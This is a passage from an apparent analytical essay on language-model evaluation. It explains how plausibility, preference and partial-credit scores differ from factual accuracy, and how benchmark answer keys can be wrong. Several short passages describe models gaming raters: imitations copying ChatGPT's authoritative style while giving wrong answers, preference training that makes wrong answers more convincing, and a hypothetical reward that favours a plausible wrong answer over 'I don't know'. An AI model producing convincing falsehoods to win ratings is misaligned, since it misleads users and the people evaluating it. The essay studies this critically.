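This was a fair use of the ratings, because OpenAI wanted to know whether readers would believe invented news, and that didn't require checking the stories. But the scores don't show that larger versions wrote more accurate stories. Although one question asked about accuracy, readers could answer it only from their general impression. Some noticed inaccuracies or missing sources and still gave the story's plausibility as the reason for their rating. One reader called a story from the smallest of the three versions "very well researched". Another complained that a story from the same version described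 two nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea.

Solaiman and colleagues use the word "quality" loosely. They write that research on how people perceive generated text suggests that its quality rises with model size. In a report on disinformation, "quality" can reasonably mean credibility, but anyone who quotes the sentence elsewhere will probably give the word a broader meaning.

Credibility is also different from influence. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020), the published version of this research, found that people were largely unable to tell GPT-2's text from human writing, but reading it did little to change their views on policy.

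### Meena's sensible replies

Google's chatbot Meena was meant to hold a conversation on any subject. To measure its quality, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, had crowdworkers answer two questions about each reply. Did it make sense in the conversation? If so, was it specific to that conversation? "That's nice" is a sensible response to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific, because it would suit dozens of other remarks. The final score, called SSA, is the average of the two results:

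**SSA = ½ × (share of replies that are sensible + share that are specific)**

The second question, whether a reply is specific, is meant to penalise evasive chatbots. Adiwardana and colleagues built one that replied "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to every statement. Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for Microsoft's DialoGPT chatbot. But none of its replies were specific, so its SSA, the average of the sensible and specific percentages, was 35%, compared with 51% for DialoGPT.

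Meena scored 79% in open conversation, compared with 56% for the best rival chatbots and 86% for people. Adiwardana and colleagues concluded that a human-level score might be within reach.

Factual accuracy was formally part of the score, because raters had to reject a reply that was "factually wrong". But they were asked to rely on common sense and not look anything up, so a false statement counted against Meena only if the rater recognised it. The score worked as intended as a test of how human a chatbot seems. The paper's examples of sensible and specific replies include one in which Meena claims to have visited Fiji and calls it the most beautiful place it has ever been, which would be natural for a person to write but can't be true of a computer program.

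The differences in SSA scores between versions of Meena also fit this reading. Meena's developers had trained it only to predict the next words in social media conversations. Versions that predicted better got higher scores, and how well they predicted accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA. A model that is good at producing likely continuations should do well on a test of whether its replies seem natural, regardless of how much knowledge it has.

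Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledged that their fixed set of conversations was mostly small talk and left out questions such as how fast a cheetah is. They suggested that later researchers could split sensibleness into parts, including basic factual correctness.

### LaMDA and groundedness

Google did something like this for its next chatbot. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, still defined "quality" as the average of sensibleness, specificity and a new score for interestingness. But they had found that models tended to produce plausible statements that contradicted established sources, so they reported two further scores:

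**groundedness = replies with claims that known sources support ÷ replies that make claims about the world**

**informativeness = replies with claims that known sources support ÷ all replies**

If a chatbot gives 100 replies, 50 of them make factual claims, and sources support 40 of those, its groundedness is 80% (40 of 50) and its informativeness is 40% (40 of 100). A chatbot that only made remarks like "That's a great idea" would avoid ungrounded claims, but its informativeness would be zero.

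The instructions to raters also changed, requiring them to check every factual claim with a search tool when they scored groundedness. LaMDA scored 92.3% for sensibleness and 73.2% for groundedness. The two figures come from different sets of conversations, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the share of sensible replies that were unsupported. Still, more than a quarter of the replies that made factual claims lacked support from sources, which couldn't be inferred from the sensibleness score.

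Thoppilan and colleagues also trained LaMDA to look things up. In one conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, its first draft included the claim that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s, and Gascoigne had her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s, but most readers would accept the claim. LaMDA then ran two searches on the pair, found nothing to support the claim, and replaced it with a fact from a museum's website, that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement before she turned to sculpture.

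A smaller experiment shows how much a plausibility score can miss. Chatbots played Mount Everest or a music adviser, and raters judged whether each message was consistent with the role, meaning that it looked like something such a character would say. They also judged whether it was helpful, meaning that it was useful and its information was correct according to their own searches.

| | Consistent with the role | Helpful |
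|---|---|---|
| Mount Everest, before tuning | 85% | 18% |
| Mount Everest, LaMDA | 91% | 65% |
| Music adviser, before tuning | 84% | 31% |
| Music adviser, LaMDA | 89% | 57% |

Tuning made little difference to consistency but a very large difference to helpfulness. False information explains only part of the difference in helpfulness, since some of the untuned model's messages were rude or didn't answer the question.

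A grounded claim can still be false, because its source can be wrong. Thoppilan and colleagues point out that groundedness at least lets users judge a claim by the reliability of its source.

### Vicuna's 90%

In March 2023 LMSYS, a group of students and professors from Berkeley and four other universities, released a chatbot called Vicuna. They had fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Training it cost around $300. LMSYS claimed "90%* ChatGPT Quality" in the title of its announcement, *Vicuna* (2023).

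The figure came from 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories. GPT-4 compared the two chatbots' answers side by side and scored each out of 10 based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Vicuna's scores totalled 638, which is 92% of ChatGPT's 693. GPT-4 had to assess accuracy from its own knowledge, and LMSYS noticed that it wasn't very good at judging code or mathematics. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" in a note marked by an asterisk in the title, and warned further down the announcement that Vicuna might not be factually accurate.

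Even without these problems, a percentage of another model's score is hard to interpret. In a separate comparison with Vicuna, the untuned LLaMA received 513 points, 74% of ChatGPT's total. Untuned LLaMA models often failed to follow instructions at all, and few people who used one would have said it had three-quarters of ChatGPT's quality.

LMSYS soon published a better comparison in *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), which put two kinds of rating next to scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. The last column below shows the share of the gap between LLaMA and GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT's model) that Vicuna had closed.

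| | LLaMA-13B | Vicuna-13B | GPT-3.5 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's grades on MT-Bench (out of 10) | 2.61 | 6.39 | 7.94 | 71% |
| Rating from public votes | 826 | 1061 | 1130 | 77% |
| MMLU | 47.0% | 52.1% | 70.0% | 22% |

Ratings by GPT-4 and the public placed Vicuna most of the way from LLaMA to GPT-3.5, but it had gained only about a fifth of the missing knowledge, as measured by MMLU. The ratings correctly showed that Vicuna was much better than LLaMA at holding a conversation, which matters to users, but they didn't measure how much its knowledge had improved.

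### The imitation study

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) looked into this mismatch in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training their own imitations of ChatGPT. Like LMSYS, they used conversations from the website ShareGPT, but they also used ChatGPT replies from two other sources.

Seventy-one crowdworkers compared the imitations' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which reply. Three people rated each pair, and each could choose either reply or call it a tie. The crowdworkers rated about 70% of the imitations' replies as equal to ChatGPT's or better, and Gudibande and colleagues write that they were initially surprised by how good the models seemed.

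They then tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with short answers.

| | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Before imitation training | 17 | 20 |
| After training on general conversations | 10 | 15 |
| After training on ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on general conversations had made the models popular with raters, but it left them further behind ChatGPT on facts than before. Some of the drop may be due to the scoring, which required an exact match with the recorded answer and so penalized chatty replies. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training conflicts with this kind of test. But that wouldn't explain why raters saw so little difference between these models and ChatGPT.

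The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, untuned LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, the imitation model with the most training 81% of the time, and ChatGPT, when asked again, 83% of the time. GPT-4 rated 57% of untuned LLaMA's replies as authoritative in tone, compared with 98% for both that imitation model and ChatGPT.

One of the paper's examples is a question about how one machine learning method, actor-critic, improves on another, REINFORCE. ChatGPT and the imitation both open with an overview, list the differences and end with a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct, while the imitation's is completely wrong. A crowdworker who hadn't studied the subject would have had almost no way to tell which answer was better.

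The ratings partly reflected ability. They rose when the researchers started from a larger model, and larger models also did better on the factual tests. When the researchers added more imitation data, the ratings soon levelled off. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern as the crowdworkers', so using an AI judge would not have exposed the problem.

Gudibande and colleagues saw no improvement from general imitation on any benchmark, including MMLU, whereas Vicuna gained five points on that benchmark. Differences in training data and methods may explain the discrepancy. In both cases, most of the gap in knowledge remained.

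### Chatbot Arena

LMSYS also created Chatbot Arena, which opened in April 2023 and became one of the best-known rankings of language models. According to Contrary Research, a visitor types any prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names, and votes cast after that don't count.

A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings. It looks for the set of ratings, R, that best predicts who won each contest:

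**P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))**

With the ratings from June 2023, 1130 for GPT-3.5 and 1061 for Vicuna, GPT-3.5 should win about 60% of their contests.

Voters may check the replies but don't have to, and the site has no reference answers for the questions that people make up. The ratings therefore measure preference, which can differ a good deal from how much a model knows. In June 2023 Koala, another chatbot made by tuning LLaMA-13B, was rated 166 points above the original model, enough to win 72% of the time, yet it scored slightly lower on MMLU (44.7% against 47.0%). Voters had good reason to prefer a model that followed instructions.

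Training models on preferences is riskier. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular on Chatbot Arena. Training on the site's ratings also made wrong answers more convincing in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

In 2024, the operators of the site, which was called LMArena for a time, addressed part of this problem with an adjustment called style control. It adds differences in length and formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type, to the formula that predicts each vote. It then estimates how much each feature helps a reply win and removes that advantage from the ratings. Length had the largest effect. After the adjustment was introduced, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

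Style control can't make the ratings a measure of accuracy. If two replies have the same length and layout and one of them is false, the adjustment changes nothing. It may also correct too much for length, since a longer reply sometimes contains more useful information.

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. According to the encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)*, the Llama 4 Maverick model beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena, but the version that competed was not the public release. Meta had tuned the competing version for conversation. The votes were presumably genuine, but they were a poor guide to the model people could download. Arena's operators changed their rules in response.

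*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) made a broader criticism the same month. It reports that the site let a few favoured companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score they preferred, and that Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Between otherwise equal models, a lead of that size corresponds to a 64% win rate. The paper also reports an experiment on the real site, in which entering several versions of a model gained points even when the versions were identical and their scores differed only by chance.

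The operators disputed the criticism, replying that they publish a score only for the version a company releases and that new votes soon remove any benefit from a lucky test. This is a reasonable answer about luck, but it is weaker when the versions really differ. A company that tests ten of them can still release the one voters find most appealing, and new votes will confirm its appeal. The dispute is also only about whether the contest is fair, and even a perfectly fair contest would measure preference.

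The site raised $150 million in January 2026 and renamed itself Arena later that month. Roof and Drew reported in The Information that it was valued at $1.7 billion and that its paying customers included OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft. Arena ranks these companies' models, which is a conflict of interest but not evidence that it favours them. It publishes its methods and the margins of error for its ratings. It also published the BullshitBench results, which votes alone could not have produced.

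### What each score can support

A score doesn't measure accuracy, whatever its name, if it would stay the same when the true statements in a model's answers were replaced with false ones that the raters find equally plausible. LaMDA's groundedness score would fall because its raters looked things up, and so would results on MMLU and Natural Questions, which have answer keys. The other scores would not change.

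| Score | Fair conclusion | Unfair conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's credibility | Readers would take many of its stories for real news | Larger versions report events more accurately |
| Meena's SSA | Its replies are natural and relevant | Its statements are nearly as reliable as a person's |
| GPT-4's grades for Vicuna | GPT-4 finds its answers almost as good as ChatGPT's | It knows 90% as much as ChatGPT |
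| Arena ratings | Visitors prefer one model's replies to another's | The preferred model makes fewer factual errors |

The conclusions these evaluations fairly support are often useful. A company that wants a pleasant writing assistant should care which replies people prefer, and a publisher may want to know which of two accurate explanations is easier to read.

Preference ratings can even be a rough guide to what a model knows when developers aren't trying to raise them. In June 2023, GPT-4 and Claude came first and second both in public votes and on MMLU. But the imitation study showed that a developer can raise a model's ratings by copying the style of a better one. The ratings then become a much worse guide to what the model knows.

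## When does a reasonable wrong answer deserve credit?

Giving some credit for reasonable wrong answers can separate models that all-or-nothing marking scores the same. If one model names New York as the capital of the United States and another replies "settling dog transparent", all-or-nothing marking gives both zero, although the first model has learned more. Partial credit can also show that a weak model is improving before it gets anything completely right. It also makes sense when an inexact answer is still useful or a question has no single right answer. However, grading by plausibility alone can hide how often a model is wrong.

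How far these arguments go depends on the kind of question and on what the grade is for.

### When the right answer is the most plausible one

Tests of common sense often include questions about what would probably happen next or how someone would probably feel. In one question from the Social IQa benchmark, Ash retakes a failed test and does better, and the possible answers are that Ash will feel relieved, accomplished or proud. No fact settles this, so the right answer can only be the one people find most plausible. On such questions, an evaluator can accept an answer for being plausible, as long as the answer key reflects what people think.

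Palta, Balepur and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, checked the answer keys of two benchmarks. They sampled 125 questions from Social IQa, which offers three options per question, and 125 from CommonsenseQA, which offers five. People rated each option from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"). Each person rated at most one option per question, so they judged it on its own. Each of the 1,000 options received five ratings, for a total of 5,000.

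In 22.4% of the questions from each test, the option with the highest average rating was not the official answer. In the question about Ash, raters gave "proud" an average of 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6. "Proud" is not the official answer, so a model that chose it would lose the mark even though it agreed with the raters.

Many of these questions were faulty, most often because they were ambiguous or their options didn't fit. One question asks what friends might do plenty of when they get together to watch a film, and "enjoy stories", "pass time" and "have fun" are all acceptable. Another asks what Skylar needs to do before going back to check the stove, and the options are "anxious", "good" and "needed to have turned on the toaster". Palta and colleagues also inspected an equal number of questions on which the key and the ratings agreed, and found no prominent problem in the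 vast majority.

The official answers to that fifth of the questions may not all be wrong, because some of the mismatches probably come from the rating method. An average of five ratings is noisy, and the raters agreed only moderately, especially about social situations. When people saw all the options together, they chose the official answer about 70% of the time on the disputed questions, compared with about 93% on the others.

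Still, the disputed questions had a large effect on models' scores. The published percentages imply that GPT-4 missed 39 questions, 23 of them disputed, although disputed questions made up less than a quarter of the set. Counting all 39 as failures of common sense would blame GPT-4 for some of the tests' faults. A reasonable "wrong" answer to a question like the one about Ash should get full credit, or the question should be removed.

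### True answers that are less specific

Factual questions often have right answers at several levels of detail. The Guildhall School of Music and Drama has its headquarters in the Barbican Centre, which is in London. If the answer key contains only "Barbican Centre", a model that answers "London" gets no credit, even though its answer is true.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, propose a method called GRANOLA, which compares each answer with a list of correct answers ordered from the most specific to the least. An answer that matches any of them counts as accurate. It also gets a score for how informative it is:

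**informativeness = e^(−λ(i − 1))**

Here i is the position of the most specific match on the list, and λ sets how quickly credit falls as answers get vaguer. With λ at 0.69, each step down the list halves the credit.

| Answer | Usual mark | GRANOLA accuracy | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barbican Centre | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| London | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Royal Albert Hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

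GRANOLA gives credit for vague answers that are true, but not for specific answers that are nearly right. Someone who answers "the Royal Albert Hall" gets no credit because the answer is false, even though the hall is in the right city, London.

Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT several times when Mark Bils was born. Its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. The true date is 1 December 1958, so all three were wrong, but each had the right year. If the model had answered only "1958", it would have been right. The year was apparently reliable and the day and month were guesses, but a reader who sees only "19 May 1958" can't tell that.

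They therefore tried a method for getting models to leave out details they would probably get wrong. The model answers the same question several times, and a second step writes a single answer from what those answers have in common. They tested this on 12,452 questions with two versions of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. When the models answered normally, accepting vaguer answers raised their accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, because they rarely gave any. With the combined answers, the gain was nearly 20 points. The smaller version's errors fell from 50% of questions to a little over a third. Letting it reply "I don't know" reduced errors about as much, but it then declined to answer as many as 20% of the questions, compared with 7% when its answers were combined.

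Vague answers are easier to guess, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge. A model that knows only that a person has a Russian-sounding name can guess that they were born in Russia, and will often be right. The method also accepts "an economist" as an answer to who August von Hayek's child was. That is true of Friedrich Hayek, but it wouldn't satisfy many people who asked. The informativeness score reduces the credit for such answers, but it doesn't show whether the model knew the answer or guessed it.

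### Credit for each correct digit

Partial credit can also change how progress looks. Researchers had reported that some abilities, such as adding long numbers, were missing from small models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. The jumps in these "emergent" abilities worried people who wanted to predict what the next model could do. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the marking scheme had produced many of the jumps.

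Suppose a sum has an answer of L digits, and a model gets each digit right with probability p. If the digits are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is:

**P(all digits right) = p^L**

The table applies this to four invented models, each larger than the last, and a five-digit answer.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average digits right, out of 5 | Answers fully right |
|---|---|---|
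| 30% | 1.5 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 3.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 4.5 | 59% |

Each model gets one more digit right than the one before. Under all-or-nothing marking, however, the two smallest appear unable to add, and the largest appears to have learned suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in the GPT-3 family's answers to multiplication and addition problems. When they rescored the same answers by how much of each was wrong, the jump became a smooth improvement. They also found that more than 92% of the published claims of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, relied on one of two all-or-nothing measures, which gave credit only for matching the reference answer exactly or for choosing the right option.

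Marking schemes don't explain every jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reported three tasks on which the jump remained when answers could earn partial credit. According to a review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the choice of measure explains some reported cases, but researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures and inside models during training.

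Partial credit for correct digits is useful for tracking progress, but it is a poor way to decide whether to trust a calculator. If a bill totals $7,431, answers of $7,430 and $1,431 would get the same mark because each has one wrong digit, even though the first is off by $1 and the second by $6,000.

### Lists of possible diagnoses

When a patient has puzzling symptoms, a doctor draws up a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain them, and then orders tests to narrow it down. Most of the conditions will turn out to be wrong, but including them isn't a mistake, because listing a disease asserts only that it is worth considering. The doctor wants the listed conditions to be plausible, and then uses the tests to check them.

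Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview on 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two doctors graded its lists of possible diagnoses on a scale that gives credit for near misses. Buckley, Crowe and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses*, set out the scale as follows.

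| Score | Best suggestion on the list |
|---|---|
| 5 | The actual diagnosis |
| 4 | Something very close, but not exact |
| 3 | Something closely related that might have helped |
| 2 | Something related, but unlikely to help |
| 0 | Nothing close |

The scale ignores wrong suggestions. Buckley and colleagues describe a patient who had neurosyphilis. GPT-4 listed 12 conditions, with syphilis tenth, and scored 5. Meta's Llama 3.1 listed several of the same conditions but not syphilis, and scored 2.

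The model's success rate depends heavily on how much credit it gets for near misses. Across the same set of lists, the first suggestion was correct in 52% of cases, the correct diagnosis appeared somewhere on the list in 78.3%, and the list included something that might have helped in 97.9%. The 78.3% figure is the most relevant to a doctor who will investigate every suggestion, and the 52% figure is the most relevant to a patient who reads only the first.

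Brodeur and colleagues also compared a later version, o1, with two experienced doctors on 76 real emergency cases. When patients first arrived, o1 named the exact diagnosis or something very close in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the doctors. By the time patients were admitted, the figures were 81.6% for o1 and 78.9% and 69.7% for the doctors. The graders didn't know which lists came from the model, and they gave the same score only 54% of the time, so how close a wrong answer must be to earn credit is partly a matter of opinion.

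Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) graded much more strictly in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*. They gave 21 models questions with several correct options and failed any response that missed a correct option or included an incorrect one. The models often failed more than 80% of the questions on differential diagnosis. A rule that treats four correct candidates out of five as a failure will make any model look poor, but the cases were different, so nobody can say how much of the contrast with o1-preview comes from the marking.

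Under lenient marking, a model could earn credit by listing every disease it can name. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) discourages this by deducting a point for each suggestion beyond the tenth, or beyond twice the number of reference diagnoses if that is higher.

When related diagnoses earn credit, a list without the right answer can outscore one that has it. In *H-DDx*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025) score lists of possible diagnoses using an international classification that groups diseases into families. If the patient has influenza, another respiratory infection earns some credit and migraine earns none. In one case, an invented patient had bronchiectasis, a disease of the airways. GPT-4o scored 0.21 with a list that included it, while MediPhi, a model tuned for medicine, scored 0.57 without it. Across all the cases, MediPhi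 ranked 20th of 22 models at including the right diagnosis but second on the new score.

Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the usual measure undervalues specialised models, but their example is less convincing than it sounds. The score compares each model's list with a reference list of five conditions that a doctor should consider. MediPhi named three of them, bronchitis, tuberculosis and lung cancer. GPT-4o named only one of the five, bronchiectasis, but that was the condition the patient had. MediPhi deserves credit for a sensible set of candidates, but the patient would still have been better off with GPT-4o's list.

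### Wrong options in exams

In a multiple-choice exam, a wrong choice can show that a student knows part of the answer. Suppose 200 students have to say who discovered penicillin, and the options are Alexander Fleming, Louis Pasteur, Isaac Newton and Napoleon. None of them knows the answer, but 100 know that it was a microbiologist, and they split evenly between Fleming and Pasteur. The other 100 guess at random, with 25 choosing each option.

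Seventy-five students choose Pasteur, and 50 of them have partial knowledge. None of the 50 who choose Newton or Napoleon do. Choosing Pasteur is therefore better evidence of knowledge than choosing Newton, and a fair examiner might give it some credit. The 75 who choose Fleming know as much on average as those who choose Pasteur, yet ordinary marking gives the Fleming group full marks and the Pasteur group none.

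Some wrong options are tempting because they match a popular misconception, but the argument assumes they are tempting because they are partly right. A student who thinks summer comes from the Earth being closer to the Sun has learned something false, and one who had never thought about it might do better by guessing. Larger models were less truthful than smaller ones on TruthfulQA for much the same reason. A high plausibility score doesn't distinguish a partly right answer from a popular misconception, so an examiner needs to know why each wrong option attracts people.

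With a language model, an evaluator can sometimes look at the probability it gives to every option. The Brier score uses these probabilities to measure error, so lower is better:

**Brier score = Σ (probability given to an option − correct value)²**

The correct value is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Imagine two models that both choose Pasteur.

| | Fleming | Pasteur | Newton | Napoleon | Brier score |
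|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45% | 50% | 3% | 2% | 0.55 |
| Model B | 5% | 50% | 30% | 15% | 1.27 |

When two models answer a question wrong, ordinary marking gives both zero, even if one gave the right answer almost as much probability as the answer it chose. That model earns partial credit for the probability it gave the right answer, which is more direct evidence of partial knowledge than the plausibility of its wrong answer. The Brier score uses these probabilities. When Schaeffer and colleagues applied it to Google's LaMDA models, apparent jumps in ability on multiple-choice tests disappeared.

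The score can also improve without any gain in knowledge. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) raises this objection by considering two models that give the same probabilities whatever the question. One always puts all its probability on the first of four options, and its average score is 1.5 if the right answers are evenly spread. The other hedges by giving each option 25% and scores 0.75, which is half the error.

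### When someone acts on the answer

So far, reasonable errors have mostly earned credit for what they reveal about the model. They can also mislead users, who can ignore nonsense but may believe a near miss and act on it.

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot when the last train home leaves, and the correct answer is 10:15 p.m. The traveller has a 90% chance of believing a plausible answer and otherwise looks up the time, which takes $1 worth of effort. Missing the train means a $60 taxi, and arriving half an hour early wastes $5 worth of time. An examiner who wants to know what the chatbot has learned gives half a mark for any answer within half an hour of the right one.

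| Answer | Mark as evidence of ability | What happens if the traveller believes it | Average payoff to the traveller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:15 p.m. | 1 | Catches the train | −$0.10 |
| 9:45 p.m. | 0.5 | Waits an extra half hour | −$4.60 |
| 10:45 p.m. | 0.5 | Takes a taxi | −$54.10 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | Looks it up | −$1.00 |
| Unrelated words | 0 | Can't believe it, so looks it up | −$1.00 |

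The expected payoff for 10:45 is −$54.10, which is 90% of −$60 plus 10% of −$1. This answer scores half a mark more than unrelated words as evidence of ability, but it is 54 times as costly in a product. The answer 9:45 is just as close to the truth and does far less harm, so the size of an error isn't a reliable guide to its cost either.

The result doesn't depend on the 90% figure. If acting on a false answer is worse than having to look up the true one, a plausible error is worse on average than nonsense, however few people believe it. But a nearly correct answer can be worth having when looking up the true one would be worse than acting on the error. A driver who is told that a journey takes three hours, when it takes three hours and ten minutes, will usually plan the day just as well without having to check.

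In medicine, many reasonable wrong answers can do serious harm. *ClinDEF* (2025), a test of clinical reasoning, gives zero to a list of possible diagnoses that omits the most dangerous one. For a severe headache, a list of migraine, tension headache and sinusitis would include the right diagnosis for many patients, but it would score zero for omitting a danger such as bleeding around the brain. The rule puts the patient's interest ahead of credit for partial knowledge. Brodeur and colleagues also counted dangerous conditions separately, in 18 teaching cases. O1-preview typically included 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly better than GPT-4 or the doctors, although it clearly led on other measures.

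Confusing the two kinds of grade is especially risky in training. If a developer used the examiner's marks as the reward, the chatbot would learn to answer 10:45 rather than "I don't know", and that answer would cost the traveller an extra $53 on average.

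## Which checks can catch a plausible error?

A check can catch a plausible error if its result depends on something other than how the answer sounds. For example, a traveller who is told that the last train leaves at 10:45 can look at the timetable. Evaluators use recorded answers, sources, scoring rules, software tests and formal proofs. Each still misses some plausible errors, often because the material the evaluator relies on contains a mistake.

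### Reference answers

The simplest check compares an answer with one recorded in advance. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI made the answer key for SimpleQA, its test of short factual questions. One person wrote each question and its answer, with a link to a supporting web page. A second person answered the question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the answers matched and the two people had found sources on at least two websites between them.

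An AI judge then compares each model's reply with the reference answer. For a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. Virgil van Dijk is a plausible wrong answer because he was the captain, but rejecting it requires no knowledge of football. The judge also rejects a reply that names both players, and it counts "I don't know" as not attempted. AI judges are often lenient when they have no reference answer, but here the judge mostly has to match the reply to the one it is given. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the judge about only two.

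Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions to find out how often the answer key was wrong. The judge marked 56 of these answers wrong. On inspection, 15 were actually right and 13 were the third person's mistakes. The other 28 revealed a real problem, such as an ambiguous question or reputable sources that disagreed, so Wei and colleagues estimated the error rate at about 3%.

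That is low, but the method can't catch every wrong answer. All three people searched the same web, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. If other sites had copied a mistake from Wikipedia, all three might have agreed on it. The format also suits only questions with one short answer. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a later version, is slightly more flexible because it accepts a range for some numbers, so 119,000 and 120,314 can both be right.

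### When the key is wrong

Harder questions need experts to write the answer key, and experts make plausible errors too. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. To make sure the questions were difficult, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) accepted only those that leading models had failed, then sent them to expert reviewers.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific papers, used one of its tools and independent experts to audit the 321 chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam that had no images. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation.

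One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element in the same column of the periodic table as helium and neon. The answer sounds clever, but scientists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms. They predict it would be a solid, and some doubt it would behave like a noble gas. Published tables of the Earth's noble gases don't include it.

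Phan and colleagues later ran their own check on questions in biology, chemistry and health, and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. The error rate therefore depends partly on what counts as an error, but all these estimates are several times higher than SimpleQA's.

The review process explains some of this. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully. In many cases, they could only have judged whether the answer was plausible.

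The rule for choosing questions increased the share of faulty ones. If people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer in the key, and the models get 80% of the sound questions right, the rule removes 760 of the 950 sound questions and leaves 190. It removes almost none of the faulty ones, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21% (50 out of 240). If the models got 95% of the sound questions right, the share would rise to about half.

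Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) tried to repair the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They confirmed 668 questions as they stood, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. The researchers used models' answers to help find the faults, so an expert who saw a plausible but wrong answer might adopt it, and the new key would then give credit for the model's mistake. Having two teams of experts propose repairs independently reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

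Physics benchmarks have had similar problems. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists examine apparent errors, mostly by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on six of these benchmarks.

| Source of the apparent error | Cases |
|---|---|
| The question or its reference answer was faulty | 194 |
| The grader rejected a correct answer | 95 |
| The model was wrong | 19 |

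In one of its mistakes, the automatic grader gave the model no credit for answering that the tension in a rope was P/(3√6), although this equals the answer key's √6P/18. The model's score on the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the physicists excluded the faulty questions.

The two scores cover different sets of questions, so the rise doesn't reflect corrections alone. On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists also reviewed only questions that the model had apparently failed on every attempt, so they would have missed a faulty answer key that matched one of the model's wrong answers.

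The same thing happened with new problems that experts had written as tests. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with web search, got 49 right. At first it seemed to have got several more wrong, but the physicists who had contributed those problems found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers all matched the corrected versions.

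When a model makes fewer mistakes than the people who write the answer key, a mismatch is more likely to come from an error in the key. That is a reason to redo the calculation, as these physicists did, rather than accept the model's answer unchecked.

### Checking claim by claim

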